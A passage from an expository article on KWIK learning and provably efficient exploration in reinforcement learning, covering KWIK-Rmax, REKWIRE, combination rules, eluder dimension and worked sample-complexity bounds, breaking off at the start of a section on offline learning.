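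Li and colleagues knew of no general way to make a noise-free learner robust to noise, and they had no bound for a noisy version of the planar-distance problem.

### Building larger learners from smaller ones

The rules for combination give the framework much of its reach.

The union rule covers the case where the learner does not know which of k hypothesis classes contains the truth. It runs one KWIK learner for each class. If any of them answers ⊥, or if two of them disagree, the combined learner answers ⊥. It then passes the correct output on to the learners and drops every one that predicted wrongly. Each ⊥ either counts toward some learner's bound or eliminates a learner, so the combined bound is the sum of the individual bounds plus k − 1.

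Suppose the output is either the distance from x to an unknown point on a line or a straight-line function of x. The combined learner answers ⊥ to the inputs 2 and 8 and sees the outputs 2 and 4. The distance learner concludes that the point is 4, and the straight-line learner concludes that the function is x/3 + 4/3. For the input 1 they predict 3 and 5/3, so the combined learner answers ⊥ again, sees 3 and drops the straight-line learner. It has answered ⊥ three times, and the most it could need is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5.

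A single noisy observation cannot show which learner is wrong, so the combined learner adds up each one's squared errors on the inputs where they disagree. With two learners and the same ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the proof allows for about 3,300 such disagreements before the comparison is reliable.

Input partition combines learners that handle different inputs. The combined learner passes each input to the learner responsible for it, and its bound is the sum of the individual bounds. Each of the k learners must work with failure probability δ/k, so that the chance of any of them failing is at most δ. This is enough to learn the transition table of an MDP. With 10 states and 2 actions, the table has 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 probabilities, each of which can be learned like the bias of a coin. At a failure probability of δ/200, a coin needs 450 flips instead of 185, so the bound is 200 × 450 = 90,000.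 One step in the world flips ten of these coins at once, because the agent sees for every possible next state whether it arrived there. The table therefore takes 20 × 450 = 9,000 steps to learn, and m = 450 serves as R-max's threshold. Li and colleagues remark that E3, R-max and most other efficient algorithms of the time already learned their models this way.

The cross-product rule handles outputs with several parts by using one learner for each part. The combined learner answers ⊥ if any of them does, and the bounds on the number of ⊥ answers again add up. Suppose ten yes-or-no variables describe a state, and the next value of each depends on the action and on two known variables. With two actions, the agent must learn 2 × 4 = 8 probabilities for each variable, or 80 in all. A plain transition table over the 1,024 states would have about two million entries. If the agent does not know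 which variables matter, it can use a noisy union with one learner for each possible pattern of dependence.

### Comparison with PAC and mistake-bound learning

Learning theory already had two standard definitions of success. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a learner trains on a batch of labelled examples and must then be accurate on new ones from the same source. A mistake-bound learner must predict every time and may be wrong only a fixed number of times.

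| | PAC | Mistake bound | KWIK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inputs? | A fixed probability distribution | An adversary | An adversary |
| When does the learner see correct outputs? | During an initial training phase | When it makes a mistake | When it answers ⊥ |
| What is limited? | The size of the training set | The number of mistakes | The number of ⊥ answers |

The PAC assumption that training and test inputs come from the same distribution fails for a learning agent. What the agent learns leads it to distant states, and the data it gathered near its starting point provide little information about them. KWIK and mistake-bound learning avoid this problem by allowing any sequence of inputs.

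A mistake bound, however, gives the agent no reason to leave a bad path. In the navigation example, a least-squares learner that starts with all its weights at zero makes one wrong prediction, on the first edge it crosses. Its estimate is then [1, 1, 1], which predicts every remaining edge of the middle path correctly. One mistake is an excellent record in mistake-bound learning, but the agent never finds the best path. Its only other errors are on edges it never crosses, and without the ⊥ answer it has no signal that those predictions are less reliable than the rest.

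KWIK is the strictest of the three standards. Balsubramani gives a short proof that any noise-free KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner with the same bound if it guesses wherever it would have answered ⊥. Theorists had already shown that any mistake-bound learner can be turned into a PAC learner. The reverse conversions can fail, and a KWIK bound can be exponentially larger than the corresponding mistake bound.

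### The price of never guessing

Imagine a lock with n switches. Each switch must be up, must be down or does not matter, and the lock opens when every switch that matters is in the right position. Logicians call this kind of condition a conjunction. The learner sees one setting of the switches at a time and has to predict whether the lock will open.

A mistake-bound learner can begin with a list of 2n requirements, which say that each of the n switches must be both up and down. It predicts "shut" whenever a setting violates any requirement on the list. The true requirements are always on the list, so the learner is never wrong when it predicts "open". When it predicts "shut" and the lock opens, it deletes every requirement that the setting violated. The first such mistake deletes n requirements, and each later one deletes at least one more. The learner therefore makes at most n + 1 mistakes,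 or 21 for a lock with 20 switches.

A KWIK learner does far worse. Suppose all 20 switches matter, so that exactly one of the 1,048,576 settings opens the lock, and an adversary leaves that setting until last. Each new setting could be the one that works, so the learner can't safely predict "shut" and has to answer ⊥ 1,048,575 times. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, gives this argument for functions that are true on a single input, which a mistake-bound learner handles with one mistake. Li and colleagues state a weaker exponential bound for conjunctions, of order 2^(n/2). Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial in n, so conjunctions have no efficient KWIK learner.

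Whether a learner should abstain this often depends on what its predictions are for. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the extreme case in which the penalty is infinite for a mistake and finite for an abstention. Someone who only wants to forecast whether the lock will open at the next setting gains little from a million ⊥ answers, because always predicting "shut" would be wrong only once. But an agent rewarded for opening the lock has to find the right setting, which takes at least about half a million tries on average with any method. The KWIK bound reflects the length of this search, which the mistake bound of 21 does not.

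Li and colleagues asked whether a single number, a "dimension" of the hypothesis class, could predict how many ⊥ answers the class requires, and left the question open. A close candidate is the eluder dimension, which researchers use to analyse exploration. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) describes it as roughly the longest sequence of adversarially chosen inputs that a learner must observe before it can predict all the others. The paper shows that it is never larger than the number of inputs or the number of functions minus one, which are the bounds for memorisation and enumeration. When there is no noise and predictions must be exact, the eluder dimension equals the number of ⊥ answers required. This is because an input extends the sequence when some function in the class agrees with the truth on all the earlier inputs but differs on this one, which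 is exactly when a learner that must never be wrong has to answer ⊥.

A learner may have to answer ⊥ ("I don't know") many times even when the hypothesis class is very simple. Suppose a rope can hold some unknown whole number of kilos from 0 to 1,000, and the learner must predict whether it will hold a given weight. An adversary can force 1,000 ⊥ answers by asking about 1 kilo, then 2, and so on up to 1,000, with the rope holding each time. A learner that instead always predicts with the majority of the remaining hypotheses makes at most nine mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them.

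If the rope's capacity can be any real number, an adversary can force unlimited mistakes too. One way to limit them is to weaken the adversary. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies a stream in which some inputs come from a fixed distribution and an adversary inserts the rest. The learner can abstain on the inserted inputs without penalty. If it knows the distribution, it makes at most 48 mistakes on the rope problem over a million inputs and abstains, on average, on no more than two ordinary inputs. An exploring agent can't rely on a fixed distribution, because its actions affect which inputs come next.

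## How does KWIK-Rmax turn such a learner into an agent that explores efficiently?

R-max counts visits to decide which state-action pairs are known, and it uses the data from those visits to make estimates for the known pairs. A KWIK learner can do both, because its predictions can serve as the estimates and its ⊥ ("I don't know") answers mark the unknown pairs. Li and colleagues therefore replaced the counters with KWIK learners and called the resulting agent KWIK-Rmax. Its guarantee holds for any KWIK learners, so a designer who knows something about the environment can choose learners that use that knowledge without a new proof.

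### The algorithm

KWIK-Rmax has two learners. One predicts the probabilities of the next states, and the other predicts the average reward, which lies between 0 and 1. At each time step the agent does the following.

1. It asks both learners about every state-action pair.
2. If both make a prediction for a pair, it copies the predictions into its model.
3. If either answers ⊥, it gives that pair a self-loop with reward 1, so that in the model the action pays the maximum and leaves the agent where it is.
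4. It solves the model, up to a small planning error, to get a value Q(s,a) for every pair.
5. It takes the action with the highest Q in its current state and observes the reward and the next state.
6. If the transition learner answered ⊥ for the pair it has just tried, the agent passes on the next state. If the reward learner answered ⊥, the agent passes on the reward. It discards everything else.

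The self-loop replaces R-max's fictitious state and is likewise worth 1/(1 − γ).

In the earlier example of the room with the job and the closed door, suppose that γ = 0.9 and the designer knows that only two worlds are possible, one with the better room behind the door and one with the pit. An enumeration learner then needs no data about working, because in both worlds working gives a reward of 0.5 and leaves the agent in the room. The door also leads to the other side in both worlds. They differ only in the reward there, so the reward learner returns ⊥ and the model contains a self-loop worth 10. Opening the door looks worth 9 and working is worth 5, so the agent opens the door on its first step and learns which world it is in from a single ⊥. An R-max agent that broke ties in favour of working would have worked m times first. Knowing the two possible worlds therefore makes the agent learn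 faster, but it does not make the agent more cautious about opening the door.

Step 6 discards data from known pairs so that the plan stays stable. While the agent visits only these pairs, neither learner receives new data, so the model and the plan don't change. The proof below relies on this.

In step 1 the agent asks for predictions about pairs it may never visit, and in step 4 it searches all of them for the most valuable plan. If one prediction in a thousand were far too high, the agent would tend to find it and build its plan around it. The KWIK protocol protects against this by requiring the learner to be accurate on whatever input an adversary picks next, including the pair with the worst prediction, so with high probability no pair has a bad one. The ⊥ answers during planning do not count towards the KWIK bound, because only a ⊥ for a pair that the agent tries leads to an observation.

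### The guarantee

Li and colleagues prove that KWIK-Rmax is PAC-MDP whenever both of its learners are efficient. Let B_T be the KWIK bound of the transition learner and B_R that of the reward learner. To come within ε of the best value with probability 1 − δ, the designer sets the accuracy of the transition learner to ε_T, that of the reward learner to ε_R and that of the planner to ε_P, where

ε_T = ε(1 − γ)²/16 and ε_R = ε_P = ε(1 − γ)/16,

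and gives each learner a failure probability of δ/4. The number of poor steps, in Kakade's sense, is then at most a constant times

[B_T + B_R + ln(1/δ)] × 1/(ε(1 − γ)) × (1/(1 − γ)) ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))).

The bracket limits how many times the agent can try a pair for which a learner returns ⊥, with an allowance for bad luck. The factor 1/(ε(1 − γ)) appears because a poor step may have only a small chance of leading to such a pair. The last part is the planning horizon, the number of steps after which discounting makes further rewards negligible.

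### Why the bound holds

The proof follows the explore-or-exploit argument for R-max, but relies on the learners' guarantees instead of visit counts. It uses an intermediate world with the true transitions and rewards on known state-action pairs and the self-loops on all others.

The agent's model differs from the intermediate world only by the learners' errors on known pairs. The discounted form of the simulation lemma bounds the resulting change in a policy's value by ε_R/(1 − γ) = ε/16 for a reward error of ε_R and by ε_T/(1 − γ)² = ε/16 for a transition error of ε_T. Any policy's value in the model is therefore within ε/8 of its value in the intermediate world. Solving the model only approximately lowers the value of the agent's policy by at most another 2ε_P/(1 − γ) = ε/8.

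Like R-max's fictitious state, the optimistic self-loops can only raise the best achievable value, so the best policy in the intermediate world is worth at least V⋆. The agent's policy may lose up to ε/8 to planning error and up to ε/8 in each of the proof's two steps between the model and the intermediate world, so it is worth at least V⋆ − 3ε/8 in the intermediate world.

*Escape.* As in the R-max proof, the agent's policy can earn less in the real world than in the intermediate one only if it reaches an unknown pair. Let p be the probability that this happens within the next H steps, where

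H = (1/(1 − γ)) ln(8/(ε(1 − γ))).

Rewards after H steps add at most ε/8 to the return, and an escape lowers it by at most 1/(1 − γ). In the real world the agent therefore earns at least V⋆ − ε/2 − p/(1 − γ). If it falls more than ε short of V⋆, then p must be greater than ε(1 − γ)/2.

The first window is the H steps starting at the first poor step, and each later window starts at the first poor step after the previous one ends. Every poor step therefore lies in some window. Each window contains an unknown pair with probability more than ε(1 − γ)/2, whatever happened before it. Each visit to an unknown pair uses one of the ⊥ answers the learners are allowed, so there are at most B_T + B_R such visits. The expected number of windows is therefore at most 2(B_T + B_R)/(ε(1 − γ)), and each contains at most H poor steps.

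The ln(1/δ) term turns this expectation into a high-probability guarantee. Suppose one ⊥ remains and the agent has a 0.005 chance of using it in each window. The agent needs 200 windows on average to use it, but 736 to have a 97.5 per cent chance of having done so.

The argument depends only on the learners' predictions being accurate and their ⊥ answers being limited in number, so the number of states matters only if it affects B_T or B_R.

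### What the accuracy costs

For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, one per cent of the largest possible value, the settings come out as follows.

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the transition learner | ε(1 − γ)²/16 | 6.25 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Accuracy of the reward learner and the planner | ε(1 − γ)/16 | 6.25 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Least chance that a poor step leads to an unknown pair | ε(1 − γ)/2 | 0.005 |
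| Horizon H | (1/(1 − γ)) ln(8/(ε(1 − γ))) | 67 steps |

Leaving out constants and logarithms, a learner needs about S/ε_T² samples to learn a distribution over S next states to a total error of ε_T. With ten states this is 10/(6.25 × 10⁻⁵)², or 2.56 billion samples for a single state-action pair. Learning the pair's reward takes about 1.28 million samples by the coin formula, again before the logarithm, or 2,000 times fewer. With two actions there are 20 pairs, so the transition learner may answer ⊥ about 51 billion times. Each ⊥ can account for 200 × 67 = 13,400 poor steps, which gives a total of about 7 × 10¹⁴ poor steps, or 22 years at a million steps a second.

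This is R-max's own bound, S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶), with the constants and the logarithm of the horizon included, which make it about 3,400 times larger. Halving ε multiplies the bound by 8, because the learner needs four times as many samples and each escape becomes half as likely. Halving 1 − γ, for instance by raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95, multiplies it by 64, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The figure of 13,400 poor steps per ⊥ applies when the agent keeps trying to reach something unknown and nearly always fails. In the door example, the agent reaches the unknown on its second step. The count of ⊥ answers is also a worst case, and the agent's choices can affect how close it comes to that count. Take the rope whose capacity is an unknown whole number of kilos from 0 to 1,000. Suppose an agent earns w/1,000 for lifting w kilos and nothing if the rope breaks, after which it gets another rope of the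 same strength. The reward learner answers ⊥ for every load that might or might not hold, and the model gives all of these loads the same value. An agent that breaks ties by taking the heaviest load could break 1,000 ropes, while one that takes the middle load learns the capacity in ten lifts. KWIK-Rmax has no rule for preferring the more informative load, and its bound is the same for both agents.

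### Why PAC and mistake-bound learners are not enough

Replacing the KWIK learner with a mistake-bound or PAC learner doesn't work, even though many problems with no efficient KWIK learner have a good learner of one of those kinds. Li and colleagues explain why using an example in which the reward depends on a hidden conjunction. The lock with 20 switches can serve as such an example. The state is the setting of the switches and, as before, only one setting of all 20 opens the lock. At each step the agent can flip one switch or leave them all alone, and it earns 1 if the lock is open.

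The mistake-bound learner for conjunctions starts by predicting "shut" for every setting. If KWIK-Rmax uses it as the reward learner, the model contains no reward and every plan is worth 0, so the agent may leave the switches alone forever. The learner then makes no mistakes, so it stays well within its limit of 21. But the right setting is at most 20 flips away, so the best policy is worth at least 0.9²⁰ × 10 ≈ 1.2. For ε = 0.1, every step the agent takes is therefore poor.

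A PAC learner fails in a different way. If it trains on the settings the agent happens to visit first, all its examples are shut locks, and "always shut" fits them perfectly. Training it on settings drawn at random would hardly help, because "always shut" is wrong about fewer than one in a million of them. A PAC guarantee limits the average error over a distribution, but an agent following the best policy spends almost all its time in the one setting that "always shut" gets wrong.

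If the learner predicted "open" for every setting until it had seen that setting fail, the agent would keep trying settings and eventually find the right one. But each failure would count as a mistake, so the learner could make up to 1,048,575 mistakes, the same as the number of ⊥ answers that an adversary can force from a KWIK learner. To be optimistic about the right inputs, the learner must distinguish what the data have settled from what they have not, and a learner can meet a mistake bound without doing this.

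KWIK learning is sufficient for efficient exploration, but it is stricter than necessary. The general theorem of Strehl and colleagues requires value estimates that are never much too low and that are accurate along the agent's own path. A prediction that is much too high does limited harm if the agent acts on it, sees the result and corrects it. Under the KWIK protocol, the same prediction makes the whole run a failure. An algorithm could therefore explore efficiently in some class of worlds that has no efficient KWIK learner, though not in the lock world, where any agent has to search.

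### The cost of planning

The theorem bounds the number of poor actions but not the computing time. Any KWIK model learner gives an R-max-style agent that takes only polynomially many poor steps, but planning in the learned model may take more than polynomial time. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* calls this weaker guarantee PAC-compact-MDP.

Planning takes little computation when there are few states. With 10 states and 2 actions, one sweep of value iteration takes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 multiplications, and 92 sweeps bring the error below 6.25 × 10⁻⁴. Now suppose the state consists of 20 yes-or-no variables, each of which depends on the action and on two known variables. The agent has to learn only 160 probabilities, but there are about a million states, and a plain sweep over all pairs of states takes 2.2 × 10¹² multiplications for the two actions.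 The agent could gather enough data to act well long before it could compute a good policy from that data.

Li and colleagues point out that an implementation needn't replan at every step, as the algorithm is written to do. The learners change only when they receive an observation after a ⊥, so the agent can keep its old plan until then. When it replans, it can start from its previous values, most of which will change little, and focus its computation on the states that the new information affects.

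Alternatively, the agent can plan only from its current state, by simulating possible futures in the model. The amount of computation does not depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead. With two actions and ten simulated outcomes for each, looking five steps ahead takes about three million simulated steps, and looking 67 ahead would take about 10⁸⁷. In practice, such planners look fewer steps ahead or explore only the more promising branches. The theorem still applies if the resulting values are within ε_P of the model's true solution, but this is hard to check for such planners.

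### REKWIRE: exploring without a model

REKWIRE is a reduction that turns reinforcement learning into KWIK regression, the prediction of a number from noisy examples. It uses neither a model nor planning, and it applies to tasks with a fixed number of steps, H.

The agent uses a KWIK regression learner to learn the value of each action directly, as a function of the state and the number of steps remaining. When the learner makes no prediction, the agent assumes the highest possible value. It then takes the action with the highest value. Choosing an action takes one prediction per available action, regardless of the number of states.

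Training examples are hard to obtain. On the last step, the value of an action is its expected reward, which the agent observes with some noise. On the step before, the value is the reward plus the best value available on the last step, and the agent can estimate this accurately only after it has learned the last step. The agent therefore learns reliable values backwards from the end of the task, and errors add up along the way. If the learner for each step is within 0.01 of what its examples imply, the values at the first step of a ten-step task can be off by 0.1.

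Earlier reductions relied on assumptions that removed the problem of exploration. *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, an online list of them, includes reductions to regression and to classification that need an oracle for the optimal state distribution, meaning a source of information about which states the best policy visits. Another needs a generative model, a simulator that can start from any state. REKWIRE needs neither, because its optimism takes the agent to the states it needs to learn about. In small proof-of-concept experiments, it learned efficiently on problems where popular exploration heuristics failed.

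Its guarantee of only polynomially many poor steps depends on having an efficient KWIK regression learner for the value functions in question, and nobody has shown how to build one in general. Efficient KWIK learners exist for linear functions, but a task's optimal values may not be linear in any features the designer knows. Later algorithms for general value functions have regret bounds that depend on the eluder dimension and grow with the square root of the number of steps, so they don't need a learner that meets the full KWIK standard.

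Like KWIK learning itself, REKWIRE and KWIK-Rmax assume that the hypothesis class contains the correct hypothesis. Suppose that every transition model in the class misplaces at least one per cent of the probability at each step. With γ = 0.9, that alone can cause an error of 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1 in the estimated value of a policy, which is ten times the ε in the example above, and more data won't reduce it. Szita and Szepesvári allow for such errors in their agnostic version of KWIK learning and prove that an efficient model learner of this kind still gives an efficient agent. They also find that learning can be substantially slower than in the standard framework, even on simple problems.

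## Which environments can be explored this way, and at what cost?

KWIK-Rmax explores efficiently in any environment for which the designer can supply an efficient KWIK learner. The amount of experience it needs therefore depends on how much one observation helps it make accurate predictions for other state-action pairs.

### Structure that saves samples

In an environment with linear dynamics, the state is a list of n numbers, such as the position and speed of a cart, and the next value of each is on average a weighted sum of d known features of the state and action. KWIK linear regression learns the weights, so a push at one speed also helps predict the effect of a push at other speeds.

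Typed terrain suits a robot whose movements depend on the ground beneath it but not on its exact position. The designer supplies a map that labels each position with one of K types, such as carpet or gravel. Each action shifts the robot by a random offset, drawn from a normal distribution that depends only on the type and the action. With two types and three actions, the agent has six distributions to learn. If an offset consists of two coordinates and a heading, each distribution has three means and six variances and covariances, so the agent learns 54 numbers regardless of the room's size. By comparison, a grid of 10,000 cells with the same three actions would have 30,000 state-action pairs.

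Brunskill, Leffler and colleagues (2009), in *Provably Efficient Learning with Typed Parametric Models*, tried this representation on a small robot crossing varied terrain and on plans for driving to work built from recorded car journeys. It captured the real movements well enough to perform well in both. Their guarantee also allows for planning errors, which are unavoidable when positions are continuous.

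In a factored MDP, the state consists of n variables, and each variable's next value depends on the action and on at most k variables, called its parents. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (Walsh et al., 2009) uses linear regression to learn further parts of such models, including rewards that are sums of contributions from several variables.

The table lists the limits on the number of ⊥ ("I don't know") answers that follow from the basic learners and the combination rules, omitting constant and logarithmic factors. Here ε is the error allowed in the predicted distribution over next states or, for linear dynamics, in each predicted coordinate.

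| Environment | What the designer must know | ⊥ answers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | The states and actions | S²A / ε² |
| Linear dynamics | The d features | nd³ / ε⁴ |
| Typed terrain, normal offsets | The type of every position | KAn² / ε² |
| Factored, yes-or-no variables | The parents of each variable | n³A2ᵏ / ε² |
| Factored, unknown parents | Only the limit k | n³A2ᵏ / ε², times the number of possible parent sets |
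| Mixture of d base MDPs | The mixing weights in each episode | SAd² × max(d², S²) / ε⁴ |

### Ten variables against a thousand states

The earlier factored world has ten yes-or-no variables, two actions and two parents for each variable. As a plain table, it has 1,024 states and 2,048 state-action pairs. To predict the next state to within a variation distance of 0.1, with an overall failure probability of 0.05, a learner using this table needs about 36,000 samples of each pair, or 74 million in total.

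The factored learner estimates only 80 probabilities. Errors of 0.01 in each of the ten variables add up to at most 0.1, and the coin formula with a failure probability of 0.05/80 gives about 40,000 observations per probability, or 3.2 million in total. Each item needs about as many observations as before, so the reduction comes from having 80 items to learn instead of 2,048.

| | 10 variables | 20 variables |
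|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 74 million | 76 trillion |
| Factored, known parents | 3.2 million | 28 million |
| Factored, unknown parents | 145 million or more | 5 billion or more |

If the agent does not know which variables are the parents, the noisy union has to consider 45 possible pairs with ten variables and 190 with twenty. The bound in the last row is multiplied by these numbers but leaves out the further experience needed to tell the candidates apart. It is worse than the plain table's bound with ten variables but thousands of times better with twenty.

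### Learning across many patients

A doctor who treats a series of patients faces a slightly different MDP each time. *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (Modi, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) models each patient as one episode of H steps. Before each episode, the agent sees a context, such as laboratory results, that determines the patient's transition probabilities and rewards. An adversary may choose the order of the patients. Modi and colleagues count the episodes in which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the best policy for that patient, with value measured as the average reward per step.

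Modi and colleagues first assume only that similar contexts have similar MDPs. Their algorithm, Cover-Rmax, divides the contexts into small groups and runs R-max on each group's pooled data. For H = 10, ε = 0.1 and a smoothness constant of 1, a group's radius can be at most 0.1/80 = 0.00125. If each context is described by five measurements between 0 and 1, the algorithm needs about 800⁵, or 3 × 10¹⁴, groups. No algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in the worst case. Modi and colleagues prove that the number of poor episodes must then be proportional to the number of groups in a cover whose radius is proportional to ε. Their proof uses many well-spaced contexts, each with a separate learning problem, and the problems differ little enough to satisfy the smoothness assumption.

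A stronger assumption removes the exponential growth. Suppose there are d patterns of response, every patient is a mixture of them, and the context gives the mixing weights. The patterns themselves are unknown. KWIK_LR-Rmax learns them by linear regression. For each state-action pair it keeps the matrix

Q = (I + CᵀC)⁻¹,

where each row of C is the context of an earlier patient with whom the agent tried that pair. For a new context c, the learner makes a prediction if the vector Qc is shorter than a threshold, and otherwise answers ⊥.

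Suppose there are two patterns and the first 99 patients all had context (1, 0). Q is then a diagonal matrix with entries 0.01 and 1. For another patient with context (1, 0), Qc has length 0.01, so the learner predicts. For an evenly mixed patient, with context (0.5, 0.5), the length is about 0.5, so the learner answers ⊥. After 99 more patients with context (0, 1), the length for the mixed patient falls to 0.007, and the learner can predict that patient's response even though it has never seen a mixed patient.

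The number of poor episodes is at most about

d²H⁴SA × max(d², S²) / ε⁵.

With ten states, two actions and six patterns (five free weights), this bound is 7 × 10¹³, against 7 × 10²¹ for Cover-Rmax. With two patterns (one free weight), Cover-Rmax has the smaller bound, 1.6 × 10¹⁰ against 8 × 10¹², because its bound then grows only as 1/ε⁴.

### When the true environment is outside the class

All these savings depend on the environment having the assumed structure. If it has that structure only approximately, the agent can use an agnostic learner of the kind Szita and Szepesvári describe, which only has to predict about as well as the best model in its class. Efficient agnostic learners are hard to find, and Modi and colleagues note that even for linear functions the agnostic KWIK bound is exponential in the number of input dimensions.

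Rewards that are only approximately linear can take far more observations to learn than exactly linear ones. In 1,000 dimensions, one can choose about 22,000 vectors of length 1 so that no two have a dot product above 0.2. Let each vector be an action, and suppose that at most one action has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. If one action has reward 1, the dot product with its vector is a linear function within 0.2 of the true reward everywhere. But however many zeros the learner has seen, the next action could still be the one with reward 1. No prediction is within 0.4 of both 0 and 1, so a learner that must be that accurate answers ⊥ up to 22,000 times, and an optimistic agent tries the actions one by one. If rewards were exactly linear and free of noise, 1,000 observations would be enough. Doubling the dimensions raises the 1,000 to 2,000 and the 22,000 to about 485 million.

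An agent with a slightly wrong class may also settle for a worse policy. Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning using Linearly Combined Model Ensembles*, study an optimistic agent that approximates the world by blending K imperfect simulators, with weights that depend on d features of the state and action. Let θ be the worst error of the best blend. The agent plans with the most favourable blend that fits its data, and stops when the reward it collects falls short of the predicted value by no more than

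3ε/4 + (3√(dK) + 1)Hθ.

With four simulators, four features, H = 10 and θ = 0.001, the second term is 0.13, where the total reward lies between 0 and 1. With θ = 0.01, it is 1.3, which is larger than the shortfall can ever be, so the agent accepts the first policy it tries.

### From ⊥ answers to the eluder dimension

According to the Alignment Forum post *reliable prediction*, KWIK-learnability is difficult to prove for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors. For richer classes, theorists mostly turned to the eluder dimension.

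Russo and Van Roy, in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*, introduce the eluder dimension with a politician who is hiding her position from reporters. Each thing she tells them must be something they could not have deduced from her earlier statements, and the eluder dimension is how long she can go on. Formally, an input x is ε-independent of a list of earlier inputs if two functions in the class nearly agree on the list (the square root of their summed squared differences is at most ε) but differ by more than ε at x. The ε-eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is ε′-independent of those before it, for some ε′ ≥ ε. For linear functions of d features, it is at most about d log(1/ε), according to *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024).

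The eluder dimension gives the exact number of ⊥ answers only without noise. With noise, a small eluder dimension is still enough for KWIK learning, by an argument that uses Russo and Van Roy's tools:

1. The learner keeps a confidence set, which contains every function whose total squared difference from the least-squares fit, summed over the data so far, is at most some β. For a finite class F, β = 8η² ln(|F|/δ) is large enough, where η measures the noise.
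2. For a new input it finds the width, the largest disagreement between two functions in the set. It predicts if the width is at most ε and answers ⊥ otherwise.
3. The width can exceed ε at most (4β/ε² + 1) times the eluder dimension. Two functions in the set differ by at most 4β in total on past data. If they also differ by more than ε at an input that is ε-dependent on some group of past inputs, that group must account for more than ε² of the total. There can therefore be only 4β/ε² such groups.

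With 1,000 candidate functions, yes-or-no outputs, ε = 0.1 and an overall failure probability of 0.05, β is about 21, so the bound allows about 8,500 ⊥ answers per unit of eluder dimension. For linear functions, the argument gives a KWIK bound of about d²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 10,000, compared with 10 million under Strehl and Littman's older bound.

The algorithms that theorists analyse with the eluder dimension do not sort inputs into known and unknown. They value each action at the highest figure that any function in the confidence set gives it, so the optimism fades gradually as the width shrinks. Russo and Van Roy bound the expected regret over T steps by about

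√(eluder dimension × log N × T),

where N is the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class closely. With an eluder dimension of 5, 1,000 functions and 10,000 steps, this comes to roughly 590, where the largest conceivable loss is 10,000.

*Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) extended the method to agents that learn a model of an MDP, and *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2020) extended it to agents that learn values directly. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists later uses in multiplayer games, imitation learning and online learning with safety constraints. A further refinement, the Bellman–Eluder dimension, depends only on how far a candidate value function violates the equation that links each state's value to those of its successors, and on how many policies in a row can each reveal a new violation.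 Steier describes it as the broadest known condition under which learning with rich function classes is efficient.

Steier's survey also covers the best-understood case of generalisation, in which an agent with d linear features needs about d³H⁴/ε² episodes, compared with SAH³/ε² for a finite table. The features therefore reduce the number of episodes only when there are more than d³H state-action pairs, a threshold of 10,000 when d = 10 and H = 10.

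### Neural networks

Even a single unit of a neural network can have a very large eluder dimension. Many networks consist of units that output w·x − b when this is positive and 0 otherwise. If such a unit has b = 0.2 and w equals one of the 22,000 nearly perpendicular vectors, it outputs 0.8 on that vector and 0 on all the others. A learner that has seen only zeros therefore cannot rule out an output of 0.8 on the next vector, so the eluder dimension is at least 22,000 for a unit with 1,000 weights. Russo and Van Roy's bound for functions of this general form requires the output to rise everywhere at some minimum rate, and Li and colleagues show in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* that this condition cannot be dropped.

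Neural agents therefore have no ⊥ answer with a guarantee behind it. Some receive a bonus for inputs that look unfamiliar, for instance because an auxiliary network still predicts them badly. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) point out in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* that the most commonly used agents explore at random. To test whether exploration theory predicts how well these agents do, they built complete transition tables for 155 deterministic tasks (67 from Atari games, 55 from the Procgen games and 33 grid worlds) and compared several theoretical bounds with the performance of two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN.

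When nothing is random, one visit makes a state-action pair known, and R-max needs at most S × A × T steps, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the length of an episode. A game with 10 million states, six actions and 100 steps per episode would need up to 6 billion. PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 95 of the 155 tasks. Across all 155, the earlier bounds correlated poorly with whether the neural agents succeeded.

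A better predictor of PPO's success was whether an agent can act optimally by choosing, at each step, the action that would lead to the most reward if all later actions were random. PPO solved 80 of the 104 tasks with this property but only 15 of the other 51. The room with the closed door can be a task without this property. Suppose the room beyond the door gives a reward of 1 per step but also has an exit into the pit, and the agent has ten steps. An agent that acts at random after opening the door will probably fall into the pit within a few steps, so opening the door looks worse than working, although an agent that avoids the exit would collect far more reward.

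## What changes when the unknown is assumed to be bad rather than good?

Every agent described so far can test its guesses. When R-max overrates an untried action, it takes the action, observes the result and corrects its model. Many learners can't do this. A hospital, for example, may have years of treatment records but no permission to experiment on its next patients. Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a fixed record of past behaviour, without trying anything new. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) points out that it suits tasks in which patients, users or students are part of the environment, because accurate simulators of people are hard to build and a learner's early mistakes can have serious consequences.

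### Two actions and a fixed record

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a record contains 1,000 tries of action A, with an average reward of 0.6, and two tries of action B, both with a reward of 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true mean of an action tried n times lies within √(ln(2/0.05)/(2n)) of its observed average with at least 95 per cent probability.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
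| Tries | 1,000 | 2 |
| Average reward | 0.600 | 1.000 |
| Margin | 0.043 | 0.960 |
| Lower limit | 0.557 | 0.040 |
| Upper limit | 0.643 | 1.960 (so 1, the highest possible) |

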